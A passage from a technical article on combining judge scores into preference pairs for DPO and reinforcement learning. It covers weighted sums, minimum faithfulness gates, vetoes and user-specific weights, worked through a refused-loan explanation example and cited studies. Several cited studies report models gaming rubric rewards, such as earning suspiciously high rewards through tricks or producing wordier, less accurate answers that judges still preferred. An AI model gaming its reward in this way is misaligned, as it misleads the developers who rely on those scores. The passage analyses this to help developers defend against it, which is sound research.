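Now suppose that the developer pools the pairs from many applicants and auditors, and that the prompts don't reveal who is asking. If 70% of the pairs comparing A and B come from applicants, and $m$ is the DPO margin with B as the chosen response, the average loss is

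$$-0.7 \log \sigma(m) - 0.3 \log \sigma(-m)$$

The second term has $-m$ because the auditors' pairs swap the two responses. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 0.7$, which makes $m$ about 0.85. If $\beta$ is 0.1, reaching that point would multiply the ratio of B's probability to A's by $(0.7/0.3)^{10}$, or about 4,800. Real training may stop well short of this, but it pushes in that direction. The auditors' pairs limit how far the model moves towards B but don't change the direction. An auditor who uses the model will get B too.

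*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with enough data, DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, the probability that a random user prefers a response to a random alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) had already proved the same for reward models. When there are only two responses, the Borda count ranks them as the majority does.

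When there are three or more responses to rank, DPO may favor one that suits nobody very well. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. DPO ranks medium summaries first, even though long and short summaries both have a higher average reward across users. DPO's ranking can also change with how often each response appears in the training data.

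Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model for all users should maximise their average reward, but show that this average can't be learned from anonymous choices, because a choice doesn't reveal how strongly the user feels. A developer who has a judge's scores and each user's weights can average the users' totals before labelling the pair. The auditor prefers A by 0.70 and the applicant prefers B by 0.60, so the average favours A once auditors make up more than about 46% of users, whereas pooled labels would favour A only above 50%. Averaging assumes that a point means the same to every user.

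In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train two small, older models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, on conflicting pairs. The margin between the chosen and rejected responses rose on test pairs that reflected the most common view, but it was negative and kept falling on pairs that reflected the least common view, so further training made the model worse for people who held that view. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) adds that a user whose tastes are unusual in several ways is poorly served in all of them at once.

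Yao and colleagues' solution is to train the model to predict a belief first and then write a response that fits it. For explanations, the developer can name the reader in the prompt. "Explain this refusal to an auditor" and "Explain this refusal to the applicant" are different prompts, so their labels no longer contradict each other. The prompt must then also identify the reader when people use the model.

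### Finding out a user's weights

The simplest way to set weights for particular users is to ask them. Explingo's Grader, for example, lets users change the constants in its total. A user could also make the pairwise comparisons that Yang and colleagues normally leave to a model. They suggest using experts' comparisons in fields such as healthcare, where the model may not know which criteria matter.

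People may find it easier to choose between two explanations than to assign numbers. A choice between A and B shows whether a user gives faithfulness more weight than clarity and conciseness combined. A choice between B and C shows whether faithfulness has more than half of that combined weight. If someone prefers B to A and C to B, their weight for faithfulness is between half and all of the combined weight. A choice between A and C shows nothing about the weights, because C wins under any positive weights. To learn a user's weights, a developer should show pairs in which each explanation is better on at least one criterion.

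In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) combined choices with direct questions in experiments on moral dilemmas (450 people) and films (449 people). A language model identified ten qualities that might explain people's choices, such as emotional depth and humour for films. Each participant then made 20 choices. In two of the three versions of the experiment, the screen also showed what the system would infer from each choice about three of the qualities. Participants either kept or removed each inference, or corrected it on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love".

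To combine the two kinds of evidence, the researchers looked for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$-\sum_{\text{choices}} \log \sigma(w^\top d) + \frac{a}{2} \lVert w \rVert^2 + \frac{b}{2} \lVert w - \bar{w} \rVert^2$$

Here $d$ lists how the chosen option differs from the other one on each quality. The first term is small when the weights explain the choices, and the second keeps the weights from growing too large. The third pulls them towards $\bar{w}$, the weights implied by the participant's answers about the inferences. If the constant $b$ is zero, those answers have no effect.

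Using the ten qualities instead of ten random directions in the same data improved predictions of participants' other choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Corrections on the five-step scale added another 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. Keeping or removing inferences added 4.5 points for dilemmas but made no significant difference for films. Wojtowicz and colleagues also extracted 15 qualities for chatbot responses, including clarity and conciseness, but these captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15% for films. They didn't test the chatbot qualities on users.

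Another approach keeps a judge's assessments of individual qualities and changes only how they combine. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts from 21 model judges on 50,013 pairs of responses. The judges said which response was better overall and, separately, which had more of each of 87 attributes. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Seven people also agreed more often about attributes (92.8%) than about the better response (57.6%) on 21 pairs chosen because the models disagreed about them.

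Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what matters, which weights can express. For each of 17 datasets, Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to the preference labels on three-quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% for the judges' own verdicts to 71.97% with the new weights, and all 21 judges improved. One dataset with obvious differences in style inflated this gain. Without that dataset, the average improvement was 3.99 points.

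Instead of setting weights, a developer could tell the judge what the reader cares about. Cao and colleagues tried listing the six most important attributes in the judge's prompt. Weighting the same six attributes with a formula gave higher agreement for three of four judges, by 1.8 to 2.8 points, and practically the same agreement for the fourth. Telling the judge that the reader is an auditor may therefore work less well than using an auditor's weights.

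However, reweighting relies on the judge assessing the attributes correctly, because no set of weights can correct a wrong faithfulness score. When judges picked different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy in only 64.2% of comparisons.

If no real users are available, a developer can simulate them. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) prompted a language model to rate 2,000 responses as one of 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. They trained two aggregators to predict these ratings from the scores of ten judges, each assessing one quality. One was a small neural network. The other added up a separate curve for each judge, so an extra point could matter more at one end of the scale than at the other.

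The measure of success was R², the share of the variation in ratings that a method predicts. The equal-weight average of the ten judges reached 0.498 and the neural network reached 0.578. But simply rescaling the average with a linear regression raised R² to 0.544. Rescaling can't change which of two responses scores higher, so more than half of the improvement would not have changed any preference labels.

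The baselines in these studies differ, so their gains aren't directly comparable:

| Source of the weights | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 choices per person (Wojtowicz and colleagues) | Random directions | +8.1 and +6.8 points |
| Corrections on a five-step scale (Wojtowicz and colleagues) | Choices alone | +2.3 and +2.6 points |
| Labels for each dataset (Cao and colleagues) | The judge's own verdict | +5.5 points |
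| Ratings from simulated personas (Sprejer and colleagues) | Equal weights | R² from 0.498 to 0.578 |

Only Sprejer and colleagues compared their method with equal weights, and they fitted one aggregator to a mixture of all 14 personas. None of the results shows how much a real person's own weights would improve on equal weights for explanations.

### When the criteria differ too

Two users may disagree about the direction of a criterion as well as its importance. A doctor may want medical terms that a patient would rather avoid. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, therefore describe each user's preferences for a task with three things: the relevant attributes, the value the user wants on each one (such as a high or low level of jargon), and the weights. A response $r$ gets the score

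$$\sum_j w_j \, g_j(r, v_j)$$

where $v_j$ is the value the user wants on attribute $j$ and $g_j$ is a judge's score, from 1 to 5, for how well the response matches it. The same person can have different preferences for different tasks. Someone who wants precise terminology while studying for a medical exam may want plain language in an emergency.

In one of PrefDisco's examples, the user is a 70-year-old flower arranger from Hanoi who needs help with a percentage problem. She has 23 criteria, including pictures, reassurance and comparisons with gardening. Each criterion has an importance rating from 1 to 5, and its weight is that rating divided by the sum of all the ratings. A generic solution scored 2.82, and would have scored 2.65 with equal weights. The difference is small because no criterion has more than 5.4% of the weight, so the choice of criteria personalised the score far more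 than the weights did.

PrefDisco tests whether a model can discover such preferences by asking. Li, Bose and colleagues created 100 personas and combined them with problems from ten benchmarks to make 10,000 scenarios. They tested 21 models under three conditions: answering with no information about the user, answering after asking up to five questions, and answering with the full list of the user's preferences.

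In 61 of the 210 combinations of a model and a benchmark (29.0%), the answers written after asking questions matched the users' preferences less well than the generic answers did. Models usually asked only one or two questions. In the flower arranger's case, the model asked whether she wanted a step-by-step solution, then used its second question to check a detail of the problem. Its final answer scored 2.56, lower than the generic answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may ask better questions.

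Accuracy also fell, from 65.2% for generic answers to 60.1% when the models asked questions first. It was 61.8% when the models received the preferences directly, so most of the loss came from trying to satisfy the preferences. Tailoring an explanation can introduce errors even when the scoring system does not reward sacrificing accuracy for style.

*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) derives a personal rubric from a user's history, without asking them questions, and trains the rubric to distinguish text the user wrote from a model's best imitation. This could work for someone who writes a lot, but a loan applicant usually has no such history with the lender.

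### How reliable are personal weights?

A single user may provide too few choices to set weights reliably. In Liang and colleagues' shopping tasks, weights fitted to about 11 pairs did worse than equal ones. Dividing users into groups doesn't always help either. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), one reward model for 21 raters identified the preferred response 52.1% of the time, and separate models for two groups of them did so 53.2% and 52.7% of the time. These figures are so close to chance that the experiment reveals little about grouping, though it does show that personalising a poor model won't make it accurate.

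Sharing information between users is the best answer to this problem. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses patterns that users have in common, so a new user's answers are needed only to determine how those patterns apply to that user. With fewer than ten answers from the user, its method scored 10% to 15% higher than a single model for everybody on AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks options. A separate model for each user performed poorly. The corrections that Wojtowicz and colleagues collected also helped most when a participant had made few choices. A developer could start a new auditor with the average auditor's weights and adjust them as choices accumulate.

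The number of labels needed depends on the judge. Cao and colleagues found that reweighting with 32 labels per dataset improved two of the four judges they tested and made the other two slightly worse. With 256 labels, it improved all four by 1.7 to 4.1 points. Few individuals will provide 256 labels, but a group of auditors could.

Another concern is that simulated personas may not resemble the people they represent. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that using language models as both judges and users is somewhat circular. When they fitted a separate aggregator to each persona, R² ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student. They suspect that some personas rate more consistently than others, in which case the range is weak evidence about real children and students. PrefDisco also uses simulated users.

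Personas are still useful for testing software. A developer can give a simulated auditor known weights and check whether the system recovers them from 20 choices, but must ask real auditors to learn what they want.

What people say they want can also differ from what they choose. In the films experiment, participants who kept or removed inferences preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to one based on choices alone, although it predicted their choices no better. A user's approval of a set of weights is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right. But choices aren't always better evidence, because they depend on what the user can see.

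### Should users decide how much faithfulness matters?

Liao and colleagues' participants rated faithfulness as the most important criterion overall. People who read actual explanations may reward something else, as a study of film recommendations by Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, suggests. Their system recommended a film by following a path through a database, for example from a drama the user had watched to another drama. A language model wrote explanations from 18 different prompts, and 216 people rated examples from five of them. (Some of the prompts were for readers who understand recommender systems, but the researchers left these out of the study with people, so it doesn't compare lay and expert readers.)

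The highest-rated explanations averaged 3.63 out of 5 and came from a prompt that included neither the path nor the user's viewing history. The model had invented the preferences it cited. The lowest-rated explanations averaged 3.12 and were the only ones of the five based on the real path. They were also the shortest, at about one sentence each, and longer explanations tended to get higher ratings, so length may explain much of the gap. Participants were also rating recommendations made for somebody else, so they were less likely to notice an invented preference.

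Readers are the authority on whether a text is clear enough or too long for them. But an applicant who chooses B over A without seeing any evidence about the model hasn't agreed to give up the true reason for the refusal.

However, participants in a study by Liao and colleagues rated faithfulness below clarity for assessing what a model can do, even though they had been given a definition of faithfulness. Liao and colleagues conclude that users will accept somewhat less faithfulness in exchange for an explanation they can understand quickly. One expert said that leaving out details could help newcomers, but in the terms used here, leaving out minor details lowers completeness rather than faithfulness.

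PrefDisco makes correctness a requirement outside the weighted sum, so a user's tastes can't offset a wrong answer. Shirali and colleagues mostly study how to serve users with different tastes, but they note that one policy for everybody may be preferable where a widely accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

A developer can follow the same principle by fixing the weight on faithfulness and letting users divide the rest. Any faithfulness weight above 0.5 makes A score higher than B for every user, because the weights on clarity and conciseness then total less than 0.5. If the applicant's weight on faithfulness rises to 0.55 and the other three keep their proportions, A scores 4.16, B scores 3.84 and C scores 4.55. The choice between equally faithful explanations still depends on the applicant's tastes.

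Even with a weight of 0.55 on faithfulness, gains on other criteria can offset a loss in faithfulness. Under the applicant's new weights, an explanation that loses one point on faithfulness but gains two points each on clarity and conciseness would score about 0.22 higher overall. Only a minimum standard for faithfulness can rule out such trades below a chosen level.

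## Setting minimum standards that other scores cannot offset

A weighted sum compares two explanations only by the differences between their scores. Suppose a developer would accept a fall in faithfulness from 5 to 4 for two more points each on clarity and conciseness, but would refuse a fall from 4 to 3 for the same gains. No fixed set of weights can represent both preferences, because the score differences are the same in each case.

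A large enough weight does prevent both if scores are whole numbers from 1 to 5. If faithfulness has weight $w$, one extra point of faithfulness adds $w$ to the total, and the other criteria together can make a difference of at most $4(1-w)$, which is smaller than $w$ when $w$ is above 0.8. But then an explanation with 5 for faithfulness and 1 for everything else beats one with 4 for faithfulness and 5 for everything else. If each score is the average of three readings, two explanations can differ in faithfulness by as little as a third of a point, and the weight has to exceed about 0.92. As the smallest possible difference shrinks, the required weight approaches 1, where the other criteria don't count.

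Requiring a minimum total doesn't solve the problem either. *AdaRubric* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that scores 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning. Its weighted total of 3.8 passes a cutoff of 3.5, but a minimum of 3 on reasoning would reject it. Ding's claim that no cutoff on the total can prevent this is too strong for a scale from 1 to 5, because a weight above 0.375 on reasoning would bring the total below 3.5. However, few rubrics give one criterion that much weight.

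### Five other ways to combine scores

The table applies five alternatives to the explanations of the refused loan, with equal weights for comparison.

| Rule | How it works | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Average the four scores | 3.75 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Minimum standard | Reject if faithfulness is below 4, otherwise average | 3.75 | Rejected | 4.25 |
| Pass/fail multiplier | Multiply the average by 1 if faithfulness is at least 4, and by 0 if not | 3.75 | 0 | 4.25 |
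| Lowest score | Take the lowest of the four scores | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the four scores and take the fourth root | 3.66 | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| Faithfulness first | Rank by faithfulness, then break ties with the average | Second | Third | First |

A minimum faithfulness score of 4 suits a developer who would accept a drop from 5 to 4 in exchange for higher scores on other criteria, but not a drop below 4. The multiplier has nearly the same effect, except that B stays in the pool with a score of 0 and can still be the rejected response in a pair.

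The lowest-score rule ties A and B because it ignores which criterion is low. A's jargon counts as heavily as B's wrong reason.

The geometric mean responds to proportional changes. A fall from 2 to 1 halves the product of the scores, while a fall from 5 to 4 cuts it by a fifth. It therefore penalises very low scores: an explanation with 1 for faithfulness and 5 for everything else has a geometric mean of 3.34, so it no longer beats A. B still wins with its 3 for faithfulness, and would win even with a 2, by 3.76 to 3.66. The result also depends on where the scale starts. If the scale ran from 0 to 4 and every score were one point lower, the version of B with the lower faithfulness score would tie with A.

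Ranking first by faithfulness puts A above B, but it also means the smallest difference in faithfulness determines the order, even when that difference is only noise in the judge's scores.

### How people combine their scores

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, tested whether people's overall ratings behave like weighted sums. They used 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation and contribution, and gave it an overall rating from 0 to 10.

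The researchers looked for a function that predicts the overall rating from the three scores, requiring only that a higher score on a criterion never lower the rating. They added an adjustable penalty that pulled the function towards a weighted sum, and chose its strength by testing predictions on held-out reviews. Predictions were most accurate with no penalty and least accurate with a strict weighted sum. One more point on a criterion raised the rating by about 0.4 when the other scores were 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4.

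This fits the idea that clarity is worth more when an explanation gives the right reason. It is weaker evidence about preference pairs, which depend only on the order of the totals. If reviewers averaged their scores and then squared the result, an extra point would also raise the result more for strong papers, but the papers would stay in the same order. Reviewers may also settle on an overall rating first and choose criterion scores to match.

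Kitch and Shah found a different pattern in hotel ratings. With the other ratings held at three stars, better service raised a hotel's overall rating most between one star and two, and hardly at all between four and five. That looks more like a minimum standard, since poor service hurts the overall rating much more than excellent service helps it. People clearly don't always add up their scores, but no single alternative describes what they do instead.

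### A correctness gate for maths feedback

*Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of DPO on judged explanations, and its total score included a gate. The explanations were feedback messages for students on why their answer to a multiple-choice maths question was wrong. The questions came from the learning platform Eedi, where teachers had written a message for each wrong option.

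GPT-4 read the question, the correct solution, the student's answer and the message, then answered a yes/no question for each of five labels:

| Label | A message gets 1 if it |
|---|---|
| Correct ($y_C$) | Makes no incorrect statements and is relevant to the student's answer |
| Not revealing ($y_R$) | Doesn't give away the right answer |
| Suggestion ($y_S$) | Suggests something that would lead the student to the right answer |
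| Diagnosis ($y_D$) | Correctly identifies the student's error or misconception |
| Positive tone ($y_P$) | Is encouraging |

The total score was

$$s = y_C \times \frac{y_C + y_R + y_S + y_D + y_P}{5}$$

An incorrect message scores 0. A correct one gets 0.2 for being correct and another 0.2 for each other label it meets. The message "It looks like you have simplified, but not fully" scored 0.6 because it was correct, identified the student's error and did not reveal the answer, but it offered no suggestion and had a neutral tone.

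Any correct message therefore ranks above any incorrect one. With a plain average, an incorrect message that had the other four labels would score 0.8 and rank above a correct message that had none of them.

For each wrong answer, the researchers had four messages, one from the teacher and three from language models. Four messages make six possible pairs, but the researchers discarded any pair with equal scores, so messages scoring 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 would produce five pairs. Incorrect messages all score 0, so two of them never formed a pair.

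The researchers also made preference pairs without the judge. The chosen response was the teacher's message for the student's actual answer, and the rejected one was a teacher's message for a different wrong answer or a different question. Messages about the same question tend to be similar in style and content, so these pairs mostly teach the model to address the right error.

Scarlatos and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small model, on the teachers' messages, and then used DPO. GPT-4 scored the results:

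| Source of the messages | Correct | Not revealing | Suggestion | Diagnosis | Tone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Llama 2, prompting alone | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Llama 2, supervised fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| DPO on scored pairs | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
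| DPO on scored and mismatched pairs | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Prompting alone and supervised fine-tuning both scored 0.49. With prompting alone, the model was always encouraging but gave away the answer 37% of the time. After fine-tuning, it almost never gave away the answer but was encouraging in only 19% of messages. Without the gate, prompting would have scored 0.69 and fine-tuning 0.60, because the prompted model's incorrect messages would have kept their credit for tone and other qualities.

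The gate ensured that DPO never trained the model to prefer a message GPT-4 had marked incorrect over one it had marked correct. The study doesn't show how much this helped, because the researchers didn't train a version without the gate. Correctness rose by 0.05 with the scored pairs and by another 0.07 with the mismatched pairs, which didn't depend on the gate.

Even with the gate, the best DPO model averaged 0.71, almost as high as the teachers' 0.73, although 23% of its messages were incorrect, compared with 9% of theirs. The gate prevents other qualities from offsetting an error within a message, but averaging lets high scores on correct messages offset low scores on incorrect ones. The model's correct messages earned about 92% of the available credit and the teachers' about 80%, largely because the teachers offered fewer suggestions and less encouragement. This made up for most of the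 difference in correctness. To make that difference visible, developers can report the share of explanations that pass the gate separately from the average score of those that pass.

### A gate is only as good as its judge

Scarlatos and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human labels for 80 messages. Their correctness labels matched 77% of the time. GPT-4 passed 82% of the messages that people labeled correct, and people agreed with 80% of its passes. These figures imply that it also passed about 30% of the messages people labeled incorrect. The human labels were imperfect too, since the annotators agreed with one another only moderately.

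GPT-4 tended to accept feedback that sounded convincing. In one question, a shop takes 20% off a jacket and a loyalty card takes a further 10% off the reduced price. A student gave the total reduction as 8%, and the feedback attributed the error to adding the two discounts. Adding them would give 30%, so the diagnosis was wrong, but GPT-4 accepted it.

Errors like these weaken the gate's control over preference pairs. Take a pair with one correct and one incorrect message, and assume that the judge's errors on the two are independent:

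| What the judge does | Share of pairs | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| Passes only the correct message | 57% | The gate, correctly |
| Passes both | 25% | The other four labels |
| Fails both | 13% | Nothing, because the pair is a tie |
| Passes only the incorrect message | 5% | The gate, wrongly |

In a quarter of the pairs that the gate was supposed to settle, qualities such as tone would decide instead.

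Newer judges are much better at school maths, but if the judge has no evidence about the model, a faithfulness gate tests plausibility instead. It might reject A and pass B, and A's other scores could not make up for the rejection. An error at the gate can therefore do more damage than the same error in an average.

One remedy is to put the evidence into the criteria. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to be faithful to images, the judge checks each response against criteria written for that example and never sees the image. For the refused loan, the developer could write two criteria from the record of altered entries: the explanation must give the applicant's debts as the main reason, and it must not present time in the job as a main reason. A judge can check both by reading the explanation, although any mistake in the record would carry over into the criteria.

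Developers should also test a gate on explanations they know to be good. The rubric-writing prompt in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* requires the reference answer to satisfy every essential item, and any failure counts as a mistake in the rubric.

A vague explanation can easily pass a minimum standard that checks only for false statements. GPT-4's own feedback had the highest correctness in the table, but Scarlatos and colleagues noticed that it often avoided mistakes by not stating clearly what the student had done wrong. Similarly, "Your application did not meet our lending criteria" is true but doesn't explain why the applicant was rejected. A minimum standard for faithfulness therefore has to require explanations to state the main cause, as well as forbid false ones.

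### Choosing the cutoff

With a cutoff of 3 instead of 4, B passes and beats A again. The developer should base the cutoff on what each score means. If a 3 means that the main cause appears but another cause gets more emphasis, as in the anchored levels suggested earlier, a cutoff of 3 is too low for an applicant who will act on the explanation.

A small change in a score near the cutoff can determine whether an explanation passes or fails. Suppose a judge gives an explanation 4 for faithfulness on 70% of readings and 3 on the rest. With one reading and a cutoff of 4, the explanation fails 30% of the time. Taking the majority of three readings lowers this to 22%, and of five readings to 16%. A developer could also leave explanations out of the training data when their readings fall on both sides of the cutoff.

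Minimum standards also reduce the amount of data. If 60% of explanations pass and the results are independent, both explanations in a pair pass only 36% of the time, but at least one passes 84% of the time. Requiring only the chosen response to pass therefore keeps far more pairs. Ding required both responses to meet a minimum on every criterion. On a benchmark of web tasks, an agent trained with DPO on these pairs succeeded 27.8% of the time, compared with 25.2% for one trained without the minimums. The result suggests that filtering can be worth the lost data, although those tasks are very different from writing explanations.

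Cases in which every explanation fails the minimum standard are probably the ones where the real reason is hardest to explain. If the developer discards them, the model trains mostly on easy cases. Generating more candidate explanations for the hard cases is better than lowering the standard.

Adding gates makes the problem worse. If explanations pass each of four independent gates 80% of the time, only 41% pass all four. One version of the medical experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* required answers to meet all the criteria at once. In about two-thirds of the groups of answers sampled during training, every answer then received the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from those groups.

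The same experiments suggest that a hard gate isn't always necessary. These were the scores on the physicians' criteria after training:

| How the reward combined the criteria | Score |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 |
| Two to five groups, all or nothing | 36.8 |
| Two to five groups, with partial credit | 36.3 |
| One group, all or nothing | 36.9 |

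The grouped versions also rewrote the criteria and added conditions that void a group's credit, such as when a response delays urgent care. Partial credit worked about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, and changing the weights didn't help. All of these scores were well below the untrained model's, partly because the model could still make up for failing one group with credit from another.

### Veto rules in reinforcement learning

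In reinforcement learning, researchers often call a gate a veto. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) let a failure on a critical criterion cancel the rewards from all the others. They looked for suspiciously high rewards in early training runs, worked out how the model had earned them, and wrote a rubric to catch the same tricks in later runs. They report that this made training more stable and allowed longer runs.

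The details of a veto matter when totals can be negative. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the total by 0 if a response violates any of its rules against exploiting the reward. That works with positive totals, but standardised scores can produce negative ones. Multiplying a total of −0.5 by 0 would raise it, and the violation would improve the response's rank. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids this with a one-sided veto:

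$$\bar{z} = z - v \max(z, 0)$$

Here $z$ is the original reward, $\bar{z}$ is the reward after the veto, and $v$ is 1 if the response breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. A violation cancels a positive reward and leaves a negative one unchanged. Passing the check adds nothing to the reward. This isn't enough for preference pairs, because a vetoed response with a score of 0 would still be preferred to an acceptable one with a score of −0.5. A developer who uses standardised scores should rank every failing explanation below every passing one.

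A milder rule withholds only the credit that depends on the essential criterion. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that when one objective is much easier than another, a model may concentrate on the easy one even if the harder one has more weight. Giving the easier reward only when the harder one reached a threshold improved the harder objective more than a larger weight did.

In the loan example, clarity and conciseness would count only when faithfulness is at least 4. B's total would then be $(3 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.75$, and A would keep its 3.75. A version of B with 2 for faithfulness would get 1.5, so explanations that fall below the minimum can still be ranked.

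A minimum standard can't catch a failure that the rubric doesn't cover. In one medical experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, strong judges using a rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The rubric rewarded complete answers more directly than it penalised wordiness, factual errors and irrelevant material.

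### Netflix's quality gate

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pass/fail check that Netflix tested on explanations of its recommendations. One such explanation begins "A funny, heartfelt holiday romance" and then compares the recommendation with something the member had watched. An explanation has to meet three must-have criteria before anyone sees it, while softer criteria cover style and relevance. Netflix keeps the exact criteria confidential. It uses a separate judge prompt for each must-have criterion.

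If an explanation fails, the system adds the judge's reason to the prompt and the model tries again, up to three times. If the last attempt fails, Netflix shows no explanation. Of the hundreds of thousands of explanations generated each week, over 75% passed within this limit. Revision recovers some of the data that a gate would otherwise discard, but it can't replace a capable model. In a test of four models, the weakest still had a pass rate below 50% after 12 revisions.

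Retries also increase the chance that the judge accepts a bad explanation. If a judge passes 30% of bad explanations, as GPT-4 did with the maths feedback, and its errors are independent, a model that writes four bad drafts has a 76% chance of getting at least one accepted. Kong and colleagues consider a false pass worse than a false rejection, since a rejected explanation can be revised or dropped. When they tuned the judge's rubrics, they gave three times as much weight to catching bad explanations as to passing good ones.

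In a five-week trial with tens of millions of members, the explanations increased viewing of unfamiliar titles by 0.2% and sessions in which members found something to play by 0.3%. The comparison group saw no explanations, so the trial doesn't show what the gate contributed. Passing the gate also doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful. The system writes explanations for each title, and a separate model later chooses one for each member, so an accurate comparison between two films may have little to do with why the recommender picked one of them.

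Weekly human reviews found some explanations that passed every must-have criterion but were still confusing or oddly framed. Kong and colleagues suggest eventually using the judge's verdicts to train the model that writes the explanations. They would hold each must-have criterion at a required level while improving the softer ones, instead of combining all the criteria in a weighted sum.

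## Building preference pairs and checking what separates them

A developer who builds preference pairs from total scores knows which explanation won and by how much, but not why it won. The criterion scores contain the answer. The score gap splits exactly into one part per criterion, which is the difference on that criterion multiplied by its weight. With equal weights, the explanations of the refused loan give these parts:

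| Pair | Faithfulness | Completeness | Clarity | Conciseness | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | −0.50 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| C over A | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| C against B | +0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The label marks B as the better explanation, but B beat A only on style and was less faithful. If the developer wants to teach faithfulness, this pair is confounded and trains the model toward the less faithful explanation.

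The pair that prefers C to A has the same gap and a sensible label, but the two explanations are equally faithful, so a model can't learn anything about faithfulness from it. Even if a dataset full of such pairs looked excellent, training on it could leave the model's reasons as unreliable as before.

Of the three pairs, C against B is the most useful for teaching faithfulness, because it has the largest difference on faithfulness relative to its other differences. But a developer who selects pairs by total score discards this one, because C and B have the same total.

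The breakdown covers only the qualities that the judge scored, so it won't show whether the chosen explanations tend to be longer or use more bullet points. Coarse scores also hide differences. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, even though the outputs came from different quality levels. A tie contributes zero to the sum, so the few criteria that don't tie appear to explain the whole gap.

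### A pipeline that keeps large gaps

Developers often discard pairs with close scores because a small lead may be noise. *FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a careful version of this rule to train a model on questions about European financial regulation. The questions came from the websites of two EU regulators, which also publish official answers.

Two large models, Llama-3.3-70B and Apertus-70B, answered 2,134 questions. Three judges from other model families compared each answer with the official one and scored it from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, topic coherence and citation quality. Each judge's overall score was the unweighted mean of the four. (An earlier passage of the paper mentions heavier weights for accuracy and citation quality, but the description of how the researchers derived the preferences specifies an unweighted mean.)

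All three judges preferred the same answer for 858 questions. The researchers kept 359 of these, in which at least one judge's scores for the two answers differed by 1.5 or more. The other two judges could have preferred the winner by much less.

Agreement between judges protects against one judge's quirks, and a large gap protects against random variation. Neither guarantees that the winner is more accurate. Take an invented pair:

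| | Accuracy | Completeness | Coherence | Citation quality | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Rejected | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Part of the gap | −0.25 | +1.00 | +0.50 | +0.25 | +1.50 |

If all three judges gave these scores, the pair would pass both tests. The example is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the 359 pairs include one like it, but no practical cutoff would rule such pairs out. Because the four criteria have equal weight, the three other than accuracy can contribute up to 3 points to the gap. Only a gap above 3, out of a possible 4, guarantees that the chosen answer is more accurate.

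Rakhmasari and colleagues did look at what separated their pairs, by averaging the absolute difference on each criterion. The table also gives the change in the judges' scores after they trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with DPO:

| Criterion | Average absolute difference in the pairs | Change after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1.998 | +0.026 |
| Completeness | 1.461 | +0.092 |
| Citation quality | 1.218 | +0.065 |
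| Topic coherence | 0.928 | +0.271 |

They conclude that accuracy drives the preference signal. They may well be right, because an accurate answer is usually more complete too. But an absolute difference doesn't show which answer scored higher. For B over A, the absolute difference is 2 on both faithfulness and clarity, although one counts against the label and the other for it. Averages of the signed differences would have shown whether accuracy drives the signal.

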